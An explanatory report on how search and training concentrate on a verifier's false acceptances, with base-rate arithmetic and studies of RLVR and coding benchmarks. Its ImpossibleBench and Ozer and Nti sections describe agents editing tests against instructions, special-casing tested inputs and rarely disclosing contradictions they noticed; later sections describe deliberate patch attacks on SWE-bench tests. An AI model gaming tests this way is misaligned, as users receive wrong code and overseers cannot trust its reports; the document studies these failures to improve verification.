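# Why optimization pressure concentrates on a verifier's false acceptances

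## What two mistakes can a verifier make?

A verifier is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer, which might be a program, a number, a proof or a design. Test suites for new code are verifiers, and so are scripts that compare exam answers with a key. Checking an answer often takes far less work than finding one, so engineers can have a machine produce many candidates and keep the ones that pass. Search algorithms, evolutionary methods and much of the training of current language models work this way. But practical verifiers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject right ones. When a process keeps whatever its verifier accepts, the wrong answers that pass stay in the output and can come to dominate it, while the right answers that fail drop out.

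*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, sorts the verifiers used on language models by what they compare an answer with. Answer checkers extract the final answer and test whether it is equivalent to a reference. Execution-based checkers run the candidate, for instance by running a program against unit tests (small automatic checks that a given input yields the expected output) or checking a formal proof in the proof checker Lean. Model-based verifiers are language models that read the answer and give a verdict.

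Calling a verdict a mistake requires a standard of what is right. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), a set of experiments on training with faulty verifiers, defines that standard as a hypothetical ground-truth verifier that gives the correct verdict on every answer. Such a verifier is usually impractical to run or impossible to build, so a more practical one stands in for it. A mistake is any disagreement between the two. Gupta and Joshi point out that the standard itself involves a choice: a correct final number reached through invalid steps is right if the task was to find the number, but wrong if the task was to reason validly.

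### A sorting program and three tests

Suppose the task is to write a program that prints a list of whole numbers in ascending order, and the verifier consists of three tests. The tests run the program on the lists 3 1 2, 5 4, and 7, and compare the printed text with "1 2 3", "4 5" and "7".

Program A discards repeated numbers before it sorts. None of the three test lists contains a repeat, so A passes every test, yet on the list 2 2 1 it prints "1 2". Program B sorts every list correctly but puts commas between the numbers. The task doesn't forbid commas, but the tests compare text character by character, so B fails two of the three.

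| | The tests accept | The tests reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Right program** | correct acceptance | false rejection (program B) |
| **Wrong program** | false acceptance (program A) | correct rejection |

A verifier is unsound if it accepts at least one wrong answer and incomplete if it rejects at least one right answer. These three tests are both unsound and incomplete.

Three numbers describe how often the mistakes occur. Suppose a class of students hands in 100 programs, of which 60 are right. The base rate *p*, the share of candidates that are right before any checking, is 0.6. The tests reject 6 of the 60 right programs, so the false rejection rate β is 6/60, or 0.1. They accept 2 of the 40 wrong ones, so the false acceptance rate α is 2/40, or 0.05. α is a fraction of the wrong candidates and β a fraction of the right ones. The share of wrong programs among the 56 that passed is a different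 number, which depends on *p* as well as on α and β.

The names for these quantities vary between papers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the same two conditional probabilities the false positive rate and the false negative rate. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) uses the statistical terms type I error and type II error. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses α as above but uses β for the acceptance rate of right answers, which is 1 − β in this report.

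### Soundness and completeness in logic and in interactive proofs

The terms "soundness" and "completeness" come from logic. A deductive system is sound if it proves only valid statements, and complete if it can prove all the valid statements in some class. Computer scientists adopted both terms for proof systems, in which a prover supplies an argument and a verifier checks it.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, let the prover and verifier exchange messages and toss coins, and allowed a small chance of error in return. They gave the prover unlimited computing power and the verifier only a modest amount. Their definition requires the verifier to accept a true statement with overwhelming probability when it interacts with the intended prover, and to accept a false statement with only negligible probability, whatever machine takes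 the prover's place.

One of their examples shows how a verifier can meet the second condition. The prover wants to convince the verifier that a number *y* is not a square modulo *x*, meaning that no whole number squared leaves the same remainder as *y* on division by *x*. The verifier secretly tosses *n* coins. For each head it sends a random square modulo *x*, and for each tail it sends *y* times a random square. The prover must then name every toss. If the statement is true, the messages sent for tails are not squares, so a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell them from the messages sent for heads. If the statement is false, *y* is itself a square, so every message is a random square and the prover can only guess. No strategy gives it a better chance than 2⁻ⁿ of naming all the tosses correctly, which is about one in a million for 20 coins.

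The 1989 definition numbers its two conditions but doesn't name them. *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* (Furer, Goldreich and colleagues, 1989) calls the condition on true statements completeness and the condition on false ones soundness. Completeness requires that one prover succeeds, while soundness requires that every prover fails. The paper shows that any interactive proof for a class of statements can be converted into one that never rejects a true statement from an honest prover. However, a proof system that never accepts a false statement exists only for NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have a short certificate that an ordinary computer can check quickly. Furer and colleagues started from the intuition that the prover is in some sense responsible for completeness and the verifier for soundness. An honest prover can adapt to a verifier that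 is too strict, but only the verifier can prevent a false claim from being accepted.

### Why bug finders reverse the terms

Software engineers may use these terms differently. For a bug-finding tool, a "positive" is a reported bug, so a false positive is a complaint about correct code, which is a false rejection in the table above. *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, by Xie, Naik and colleagues, follows this convention. In that paper, a sound tool detects every error of a certain class, and a bug it misses is a false negative. In most papers on training language models, the same miss would be a false positive, because a wrong program passed.

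Some authors also use "sound" in the reverse sense. Reid's *The soundness of bugs is what matters (position statement)* summarises a 2005 paper by Patrice Godefroid in which "sound bugs" are bugs that can really occur and false alarms are "unsound". A tool that reports only sound bugs never rejects a correct program, so in verifier terms it is complete, though it may still miss any number of bugs. The computer scientist Yannis Smaragdakis traces the confusion to a single rule, that an analysis is sound if whatever it claims is true. Some users read a list of warnings as the claim that each one is a real bug, so for them a sound tool must raise no false alarms. Others read it as the claim that no other bugs exist, so for them a sound tool must miss no bugs.

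Bertrand Meyer, a professor of software engineering, gives an example in Communications of the ACM of an analysis that wrongly concludes that a piece of code can never run. In a style checker, this error is a false alarm, and the checker is incomplete. In a compiler that deletes unreachable code, the same error removes something the program needs, and the compiler is unsound. Meyer advises first deciding what counts as desirable. For a verifier of answers, a right answer is desirable, and acceptance is the positive verdict.

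### Worst case and average

Soundness is a worst-case property. A verifier is unsound if it would accept even one wrong answer, whether or not anyone ever submits it. The rate α is an average over the wrong answers that a particular source produces, so a verifier can have a tiny α and still be unsound.

A given program always passes the sorting tests or always fails them, so the α of 0.05 depends as much on the students' mix of wrong programs as on the tests. Suppose another class hands in 100 programs. Its teacher recommended storing the numbers in a data structure that keeps no duplicates, and 30 of the 40 wrong programs make program A's mistake. Those 30 pass the same three tests and the other 10 fail, so α is 0.75. If a source produced only program A, α would be 1.

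An optimizer that changes the generator it draws answers from also changes the mix of wrong answers, and this changes α, the share of wrong answers the verifier accepts. An error rate measured on a fixed sample of answers is therefore a poor guide to the rate later in training. Even without such an optimizer, α can change a lot. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% as the generator got stronger, which raises α from 0.32 to 0.83.

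As Meyer notes, a verifier can be perfectly sound by rejecting everything or perfectly complete by accepting everything. Some verifiers do reject everything in practice. *VerifierBench* (2026), a test of how well language models write verifiers for AI agents' tasks, found that in one batch of 222 verifiers, between 68 and 75, depending on the condition, rejected every test case for their task, good and bad alike. It is harder to be both sound and complete. Rice's theorem, a classical result on the limits of computation, rules this out for general analysers of any interesting property of what programs do.

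Learning a verifier that is both sound and useful can take many mistakes. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) considers a learner that must identify the correct verifier in a finite collection by checking one reasoning step after another. If the learner may both accept wrong steps and reject correct ones, the number of mistakes it needs grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. If it may never accept a wrong step, on some collections it makes nearly as many mistakes as there are verifiers. For 1,000 verifiers, the number of mistakes can rise from on the order of ten to 999.

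Worst-case guarantees are possible when designers can build the task to provide them. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) gives language-model agents six families of such tasks. In each, the chance that a false claim passes is provably below 2⁻²³, roughly one in eight million, even if the prover chooses its strategy to deceive. A language model acting as the verifier has no such bound. *Trust but Verify* (2026) uses language models as both prover and verifier, and claims neither soundness nor completeness. It tests only whether acceptance and rejection separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in practice, and it found almost no separation on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions.

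### Random and systematic errors

Two verifiers with the same α can behave very differently under a search. Suppose a flawless checker replaces the three sorting tests, but a faulty connection records one in twenty of its failed runs as a pass, whatever the program. This setup has an α of 0.05, the same as the tests' α for the first class of students. Every wrong program now has a 5% chance of passing, and rewriting it into another wrong program doesn't raise that chance. With the three tests, program A always passes and most other wrong programs never do.

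The faulty connection makes random errors, whose probability depends only on whether the answer is right. The three tests make systematic errors, which depend on some property of the output or task, such as a missing case or a comma. False rejections can be systematic too. For example, an answer checker that compares text always rejects 12/36 when the key is 1/3. Egashira and colleagues point out that random error rates stay constant as the model changes during training, whereas systematic error rates can rise or fall because the model may learn to trigger or avoid the errors.

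Mathematical work often assumes random errors because this simplifies the algebra. Cai and colleagues make this assumption but acknowledge that real verifiers violate it, for instance when a stock phrase makes a false acceptance more likely. Other errors depend on the question rather than the wording of the answer. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* lets α vary between questions, so a verifier can be strict on most questions but often accept wrong answers on a few.

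An exploit is a false acceptance that an optimizer can produce reliably because the verifier's error is systematic. A systematic error leads to an exploit only if the optimizer comes across its trigger. Gupta and Joshi count a false acceptance as exploitable only when the model can produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### Three forms of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours what the verifier accepts. The mildest-looking way to apply it is resampling, in which a program prompts a language model for an answer, runs the verifier, and prompts the model again after each rejection until an answer passes. Many coding tools contain such a loop.

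A verifier that gives scores allows a different procedure, best-of-N, which draws N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. The pressure grows with N because the chosen candidate has to outscore more others. Both resampling and best-of-N change which answers are kept, but not the source that produces them.

Breeding and training change the source itself. An evolutionary search copies the candidates the verifier scored highest, with small variations, then scores the offspring and repeats. Training a language model has a similar effect, but it changes the model's parameters. The main method of this kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic verifier replaces human raters. The model writes several answers to the same question, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded answers more likely and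 the others less likely.

A common algorithm for this step, Group Relative Policy Optimization, takes each answer's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the verifier accepts two answers out of eight, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a weight of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The verifier's verdicts are the formula's only information about correctness, so a wrong answer that is accepted gets the same weight as a right one.

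## Why does an optimizer collect false acceptances and not false rejections?

Suppose a coding tool runs the three sorting tests in a resampling loop. The language model's first attempt is program B, which sorts correctly but prints commas. The tests reject it, so the tool discards it and prompts the model again. The second attempt is program A, which drops repeated numbers. The tests accept it, so the loop stops and the tool returns it to the user. Both test results were wrong, but the false rejection only led to another attempt, while the false acceptance left the user with a wrong program.

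The general argument has four steps:

1. The verdict is the only information about correctness that the optimizer uses.
2. The optimizer keeps what the verifier accepts. A resampling loop returns it, an evolutionary search copies it, and a training algorithm makes it more likely.
3. The optimizer drops what the verifier rejects and tries again.
4. A wrong answer that passes therefore stays, whereas a right answer that fails makes way for another attempt, which may be right and pass.

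The claim about verdicts holds exactly for simple resampling and for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which, as Gupta and Joshi note, amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Besides the verdict, many coding agents can read the task description, the tests and the error messages. But a pass still ends the job, whatever the agent has worked out.

Such a loop never rechecks an accepted answer. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) used the standard tests of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, as their verifier. They found the wrong programs among the accepted ones by running a much larger set of hidden tests, and they note that they would have missed these errors if they had also used the standard tests as the final benchmark.

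The claim that a rejected answer only leads to another attempt needs more qualification, because extra attempts use resources and training algorithms also use rejections to update the model.

### The price of a false rejection

In resampling, the price is easy to calculate. An attempt gives an accepted right answer if the candidate is right, which has probability *p*, and the verifier doesn't reject it, which has probability 1 − β. If the attempts are independent, the average number needed to get an accepted right answer is

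1 / (*p*(1 − β)).

With *p* = 0.1 and a complete verifier, it takes 10 attempts on average to get an accepted right answer. If the verifier rejects half of the right answers, it takes 20. As long as the verifier is sound, the extra attempts cannot put a wrong answer into the output. The table gives the average number of attempts for higher rejection rates, all with *p* = 0.1 and a sound verifier.

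| False rejection rate β | Average attempts needed | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 92% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 39% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 | no number is enough | 0% |

Stroebl and colleagues make this point about proof checkers, which they treat as verifiers that never accept a wrong proof. A proof checker may reject a correct proof or run out of time, but one can generate more until a correct proof passes. More attempts don't help against false acceptances, because they don't lower the probability that a wrong answer passes.

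The formula assumes β is the same for every task, but real false rejections tend to cluster. Gupta and Joshi report on one verifier that rejected 49.0% of right answers on the hardest quarter of its problems but only 0.6% on the easiest quarter. If a sound verifier had these rejection rates, an easy problem with *p* = 0.5 would take 2.01 attempts on average instead of 2, while a hard one with *p* = 0.02 would take 98 instead of 50. With a fixed budget, false rejections therefore do the most harm on problems where right answers are already rare.

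An average β can also hide tasks on which resampling never succeeds. Suppose a verifier rejects every correct answer on half of the tasks and none on the other half. Its average β is 0.5, but no number of attempts will solve the first half. Stroebl and colleagues concede that a verifier might reject every correct solution, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice.

### What false rejections do to training

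In training, a rejected answer still affects the model. Suppose four answers in a group of eight are right, and the verifier accepts only two of them. The two rejected right answers get the same negative weight as the four wrong ones, so the algorithm makes them less likely. If the verifier systematically rejects right answers in a particular form, training pushes the model away from right answers in that form.

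False rejections are common in mathematics, where training often relies on rule-based answer checkers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a language model write four answers to each of more than 250,000 problems and collected 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had rejected. Two other language models both judged 87,000 of these (38.5%) to be correct, and the researchers found only one error when they checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand. The most common cause of false rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the answer key, followed by differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

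The 38.5% is a share of the rejections, so it isn't β. If a checker accepts 900 right answers and rejects 100 answers, of which 38 are right, 38% of its rejections are mistakes but β is only 38/938, or about 0.04. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers*, measured β more directly and found that rule-based checkers rejected about 14% of right answers on average. Over 99% of the answers they accepted were right. So these checkers are quite incomplete but close to sound, at least on a fixed sample of answers.

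Training suffers partly because the model learns nothing from groups in which every answer fails. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker found no right answer in the groups for 50% of the questions. Language models that re-marked the answers put the figure at 35%. By their marking, the model had produced at least one right answer on the other 15% of the questions and got no credit for it.

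To fix this, the researchers trained a small language model, TinyV, to recheck each answer the checker rejects. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with and without TinyV and tested both versions on four mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 54.46% with TinyV and 51.82% without it. Most of the gain came from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark the researchers had assembled from questions whose answers are hard to check, where the score rose from 58.64% to 68.68%. The average on the other three rose by only about 0.2 points, and the score on one of them, AMC, fell slightly. For a second model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain on those three was about 1.6 points.

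The benefit was probably larger than it would be on ordinary questions, because the training questions were ones on which the checker had already made false rejections. But the three standard benchmarks used rule-based marking, which may have missed some of the improvement.

A model can still learn a lot from an incomplete verifier. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker alone, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 39.8% to 55.1%. When they added a language model to review the rejected answers, the score reached 58.3%. The false rejections therefore reduced the gain by about 3 points, from 18.5 to 15.3.

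Training can also remove some false rejections by itself. A model that never gets a reward for printing commas may stop printing them, and its correct programs then pass. The same pressure makes false acceptances more frequent, because in both cases training moves the model towards outputs that the verifier accepts. But the model can only avoid a rejection if it can learn which form will pass. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, false rejections persisted throughout and affected about 20% of answers on average. This makes sense if the accepted form depends on how someone worded the answer key for each question.

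Reducing a verifier's false rejections can add false acceptances. A second verifier that only reconsiders rejected answers can lower the false rejection rate β, but it can't lower the false acceptance rate α, because it can only turn rejections into acceptances. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a language model for this role and improved its accuracy on a fixed set of answers. But when this verifier was used to train another model, that model learned to produce meaningless outputs that the verifier accepted, and its performance collapsed.

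### When right answers cannot pass

False rejections can also make the accepted answers less reliable, because they remove right answers and leave the wrong ones. In the class of 100 students, the tests accepted 54 right programs and 2 wrong ones. If they had rejected 54 of the 60 right programs instead of 6, they would have accepted 6 right programs and the same 2 wrong ones, so a quarter of the accepted programs would be wrong. If β is 1, every acceptance is false, so a loop that runs until something passes will either run forever or return a wrong answer.

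OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) shows that real tests can come close to this. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from real open-source projects. An AI system reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it passes if the new code passes hidden tests. Three experts reviewed each task before the benchmark's release in 2024. OpenAI later audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one.

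The engineers found that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve as described. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and enforced details of one implementation. For example, one test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the description didn't ask for. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

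OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, which is a minimum because the audit didn't cover the rest. Some verifiers therefore do reject all or nearly all correct solutions in practice, even after expert review, which answers the doubt that Stroebl and colleagues raised, at least for software tests.

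GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One task's tests require a parameter that the description doesn't explicitly call for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. The code may still be correct, so a pass like this isn't necessarily a false acceptance. But when tests reject almost all correct answers, they mainly select for whatever unusual property lets an answer pass, in this case knowledge of the original fix.

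OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but it also had false rejections. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the original verifier couldn't apply its hidden tests if the agent had edited one of the same supporting files. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs to this fault, and fixing it changed the grades of patches that had stayed the same. In the new version, at least one frontier model passes each of the 642 tasks, which the paper presents as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. That inference is safe only if the passes are genuine, since models sometimes pass tests that no correct program can satisfy.

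### ImpossibleBench

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) deliberately set β to 1 in *ImpossibleBench*. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained algorithm problems, and altered the tests to contradict the task descriptions. In the "one-off" version, a single test has the wrong expected result, for example 5 instead of 4. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result, so the tests also contradict each other. For the SWE-bench tasks, they ran the original correct fix against the altered tests and removed any task where the fix still passed.

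The agents could read and edit the tests, but their instructions were to leave the tests unchanged, and to stop and explain the problem if a test contradicted the description. Any pass is therefore a false acceptance, and the pass rate measures how often an agent finds and submits one. Some agents edited the tests anyway, while others wrote code that treated the tested input as a special case.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Task size may explain part of this gap. The setup may too, because the agents had a full set of tools for SWE-bench and none for LiveCodeBench.

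GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, falling from 92% with a looser prompt to 1% with the strictest. The loosest prompt asked the model both to follow the description and to pass all tests, which is impossible, so a pass under that prompt arguably obeys half of the request. But when Zhong and colleagues asked the model only to follow the description, its rate still exceeded 85%.

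Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate across all the models from 80% to 83% on the ordinary SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks. The extra attempts help an agent recover right answers, but they also give it more chances to find a false acceptance. When agents could flag a task for human attention and stop, GPT-5's pass rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though the option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

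Newer models still differ widely. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four tests that agreed with the description and one that contradicted it. GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a false acceptance or edited the tests in 86% of its runs, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did either. Sonnet's result didn't hold on the altered LiveCodeBench tasks, where *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured rates of 21.7% for Sonnet 5.5, 2.8% for Opus 5.5 and 1.7% for Haiku 5.5.

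The three models with high rates in Ozer and Nti's experiment recognised the contradiction in their reasoning in 95% of runs, but clearly disclosed it to the user in only 27%. The researchers then added one sentence to the instructions, telling the models that the description takes priority over the tests. In 280 further runs with seven models, none cheated. The tests hadn't changed, so the false acceptances disappeared only because the models stopped submitting the wrong programs that could pass.

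## What share of accepted answers is wrong?

In the first class of 100 students, the three sorting tests accepted 54 right programs and 2 wrong ones, so the wrong share, the proportion of accepted programs that are wrong, was 3.6%. The wrong share matters more to a user than α or β does, because the user sees only the answers that passed.

### Deriving the wrong share

As in the resampling calculation, a candidate becomes a correct acceptance with probability *p*(1 − β). It becomes a false acceptance with probability (1 − *p*)α, because it has to be wrong and still pass. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, divides the probability of a false acceptance by the probability of any acceptance:

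wrong share = (1 − *p*)α / [(1 − *p*)α + *p*(1 − β)]

For the class, false acceptances are 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 of all answers, and correct acceptances are 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.54), which is again 3.6%.

The same result is easier to read as a ratio of wrong to right answers among those accepted:

wrong : right = (1 − *p*)/*p* × α/(1 − β)

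The factor (1 − *p*)/*p* is the number of wrong candidates for each right one before checking. The factor α/(1 − β) is a wrong candidate's chance of passing divided by a right one's. In the class, the two factors are 0.67 and 0.056, which multiply to 0.037, or one wrong program accepted for every 27 right ones.

The table shows how the share of wrong answers among those accepted depends on the base rate. Each row has 100,000 candidates and the same verifier, which accepts 1% of wrong answers (α = 0.01) and rejects 10% of right ones (β = 0.1).

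| Base rate *p* | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45,000 | 500 | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 9,000 | 900 | 9.1% |
| 0.01 | 900 | 990 | 52% |
| 0.001 | 90 | 999 | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 1,000 | 99% |

In every row, a right answer is 90 times as likely to pass as a wrong one. If half of the candidates are right, the verifier therefore accepts about 90 right answers for each wrong one. If only one in 1,000 is right, there are 999 wrong candidates for each right one, and the verifier accepts about 11 wrong answers for each right one.

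The formula describes a fixed pool of candidates. Over a set of tasks, the number of attempts at each task can also change the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

### How much each error rate matters

Raising β has little effect at first. With *p* = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the wrong share is 8.3% if the verifier rejects no right answers and 15% if it rejects half of them. The share reaches 47% at β = 0.9 and 90% at β = 0.99.

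Among accepted answers, the ratio of wrong to right is proportional to α and, when right answers are rare, almost inversely proportional to *p*. But when nearly all accepted answers are wrong, even a large drop in this ratio barely changes the percentage that are wrong. In the row with *p* = 0.001, halving α lowers the wrong share only from 92% to 85%. Lowering it to 1% would require an α of about one in 110,000.

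If a verifier rejects few right answers and right candidates are rare, most of the answers it accepts are right only when α is smaller than *p*. For example, if a verifier accepts one in 1,000 wrong answers, most accepted answers are right when the source is right one time in 100, but most are wrong when the source is right one time in 10,000.

Two verifiers can have the same score even when very different shares of the answers they accept are wrong. Youden's index, *J* = 1 − α − β, is the acceptance rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. A verifier that accepts half of the right answers and none of the wrong ones has *J* = 0.5, and so does one that accepts all the right answers and half of the wrong ones. If 10% of answers are right (*p* = 0.1), the wrong share of accepted answers is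 zero for the first verifier and 82% for the second.

The share of accepted answers that are right, which many papers call precision, also depends on the base rate. Suppose 99% of a checker's accepted answers are right when half of the candidates are right. If only 1% of the candidates are right and the checker's error rates stay the same, half of the answers it accepts will be wrong.

### Disease screening and intrusion detection

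The same arithmetic applies to screening for rare diseases, where having the disease corresponds to being right and testing positive corresponds to being accepted. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test detects every case but gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Testing 1,000 people will produce one true positive and about 50 false ones, so about 98% of the positive results are wrong.

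Around 2000, Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection, in which software searches a computer's logs for signs of an attack. Suppose 2 in 100,000 logged events are attacks and the software catches all of them. If it also raises an alarm for one in 1,000 harmless events, there are about 50 false alarms for every real one. If it does so for only one in 100,000, a third of the alarms are still false. Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit what such systems can do more than missed attacks do.

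### Error rates on mathematics answers

Error rates are comparable only if they have the same denominator, and often they don't. Cai and colleagues report how two verifiers marked the answers that the language model Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave to MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 math problems.

| Verifier | False rejections | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 52 (10.4%) | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 81 (16.2%) | 168 (33.6%) |

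These percentages are shares of all 500 answers, so they aren't β and α. The paper calls them "marginal rates", but Gupta and Joshi repeat them without this qualification. Calculating α requires dividing the 168 false acceptances by the number of wrong answers, which the paper doesn't give alongside these counts.

The counts still set lower limits on α and β. The judge wrongly rejected 81 of the 500 answers and wrongly accepted 168. At least 81 answers were therefore right and at most 419 were wrong, so α was at least 168/419, or 40%. Likewise, at least 168 answers were wrong and at most 332 were right, so β was at least 81/332, or 24%.

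The judge accepted 168 wrong answers and at most 332 − 81 = 251 right ones, so at least 40% of the answers it accepted were wrong.

The judge's verdicts were almost worthless on this set. If *R* is the number of right answers, *J* equals 1 − 81/*R* − 168/(500 − *R*), which is at most 0.035 for any *R*. The judge therefore accepted right answers at most 3.5 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

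In one glaring false acceptance, the problem asked for the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... − 100, which is −50. The model miscopied the sum and then printed a long series of empty answer boxes, and the judge gave this full marks. The false rejections were more ordinary. For example, both verifiers rejected a correct decimal when the answer key was a fraction.

It is encouraging that the rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers, but this doesn't establish that it is sound. If only 168 answers were wrong, a checker with an α of nearly 2% would still have about a 5% chance of accepting none of them. An α of 2% hardly matters for a model that solves half of the problems, but for a source that is right once in 1,000 attempts, it would make about 95% of the accepted answers wrong.

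Other verifiers have quite different error rates. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematics answers, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. At these rates, 3.2% of accepted answers would be wrong at *p* = 0.5, and 77% at *p* = 0.01. The study's researchers created the wrong answers by corrupting right ones, so α might be higher on a model's natural mistakes.

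The survey also reports that rule-based checkers accepted only 35% to 58% of right answers to general-science questions, far fewer than in mathematics. Another study compared four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on mathematically equivalent rewrites of the correct answer. The strictest configuration accepted 53.8% of the rewrites and the most lenient accepted 95.2%. Much of the false rejection rate can therefore come from the checker's configuration.

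The measured share of wrong answers also depends on the standard used to judge them. On MBPP, a collection of short Python tasks, the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. But when researchers inspected programs on which the two sets disagreed in this way, only about half were wrong. The larger set had wrongly rejected the rest, which made the original tests look worse than they were.

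Gupta and Joshi point out that almost all of these rates come from fixed sets of answers. An average rate can also hide how a judge treats unusual outputs. In one study they cite, researchers gave language-model judges replies with no content, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these on average, and OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. Few ordinary answers look like this, so the weakness barely affects α until something makes such replies common.

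### The SWE-bench patch attack

For software tests, researchers often count the tasks on which a wrong program can pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) did this for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches (code changes) that would pass each task's tests without solving the problem. The model was given the task description, the tests and the first 30 lines of the correct patch, and could propose up to three patches per task.

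A patch could pass the tests because it was correct rather than because an attack had worked, so Rajan compared each passing patch with the correct one, first line by line and then by running both on 6 to 12 further inputs. Of 127 patches, 25 passed, covering 14 tasks. On three of those tasks, the model had only reproduced the correct fix. On the other 11, or 22.4% of the 49 tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the correct one. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier figure of 28.5%, which is close to the 28.6% (14 of 49) that results without this check.

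Neither figure is an α. The 22.4% is a share of tasks, and a task counts if even one of several deliberate attempts succeeds. Estimating α for this attacker requires counting patches. Seven of the 127 behaved like the correct patch, and 18 of the other 120 passed, so α was about 15% if all the rejected patches were wrong. This estimate applies only to a model trying to write wrong patches that pass. A model trying to solve the tasks makes other mistakes, and its α could be much lower.

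The share of tasks on which an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker. The earlier version of the attack succeeded on 18.4% of tasks with a single attempt and on 28.5% when the attacker could keep trying. When Rajan replaced Sonnet 4 with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share rose from 22.4% to an average of 57.8% over three runs. Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 35 of the 49 tasks in at least one run. The tests were the same, so the newer model revealed weaknesses that were already there.

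A patch that behaves differently from the correct one isn't always wrong, because the description may leave some behaviour open. In 4 of the 49 tasks (8.2%), Sonnet 4's patches differed from the correct one on an input that the description mentions. For Sonnet 5.5, the average was 21.8%. These stricter figures are better evidence that the tests are unsound, but they don't measure the chance that an ordinary wrong patch will pass.

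Newer benchmarks vary a lot in how often attacks succeed. Single-attempt attacks succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro V2 and on 9 of 112 from DeepSWE, another programming benchmark. An AI agent attacked 61 tasks from Terminal-Bench-Science, which uses graders for scientific work, and didn't succeed on any.

### Tiny base rates in automated program repair

Before language models could write useful patches, researchers built repair systems that generated thousands of small changes to a faulty program and kept those that passed its tests. GenProg, an early example, used an evolutionary search. Its developers assembled a benchmark of real faults from open-source programs, and later systems used it too.

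In 2015, Qi and colleagues examined the patches that GenProg and similar systems had produced. According to the summary of their results in Long and Rinard's *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016), GenProg had found a correct patch for only 1 of the benchmark's 69 genuine defects. Most of the patches from GenProg and two similar systems simply deleted functionality. Deleting faulty code can make a failing test pass, and if no other test checks what the code was for, the tests don't detect the loss. Some of the accepted patches also introduced security vulnerabilities.

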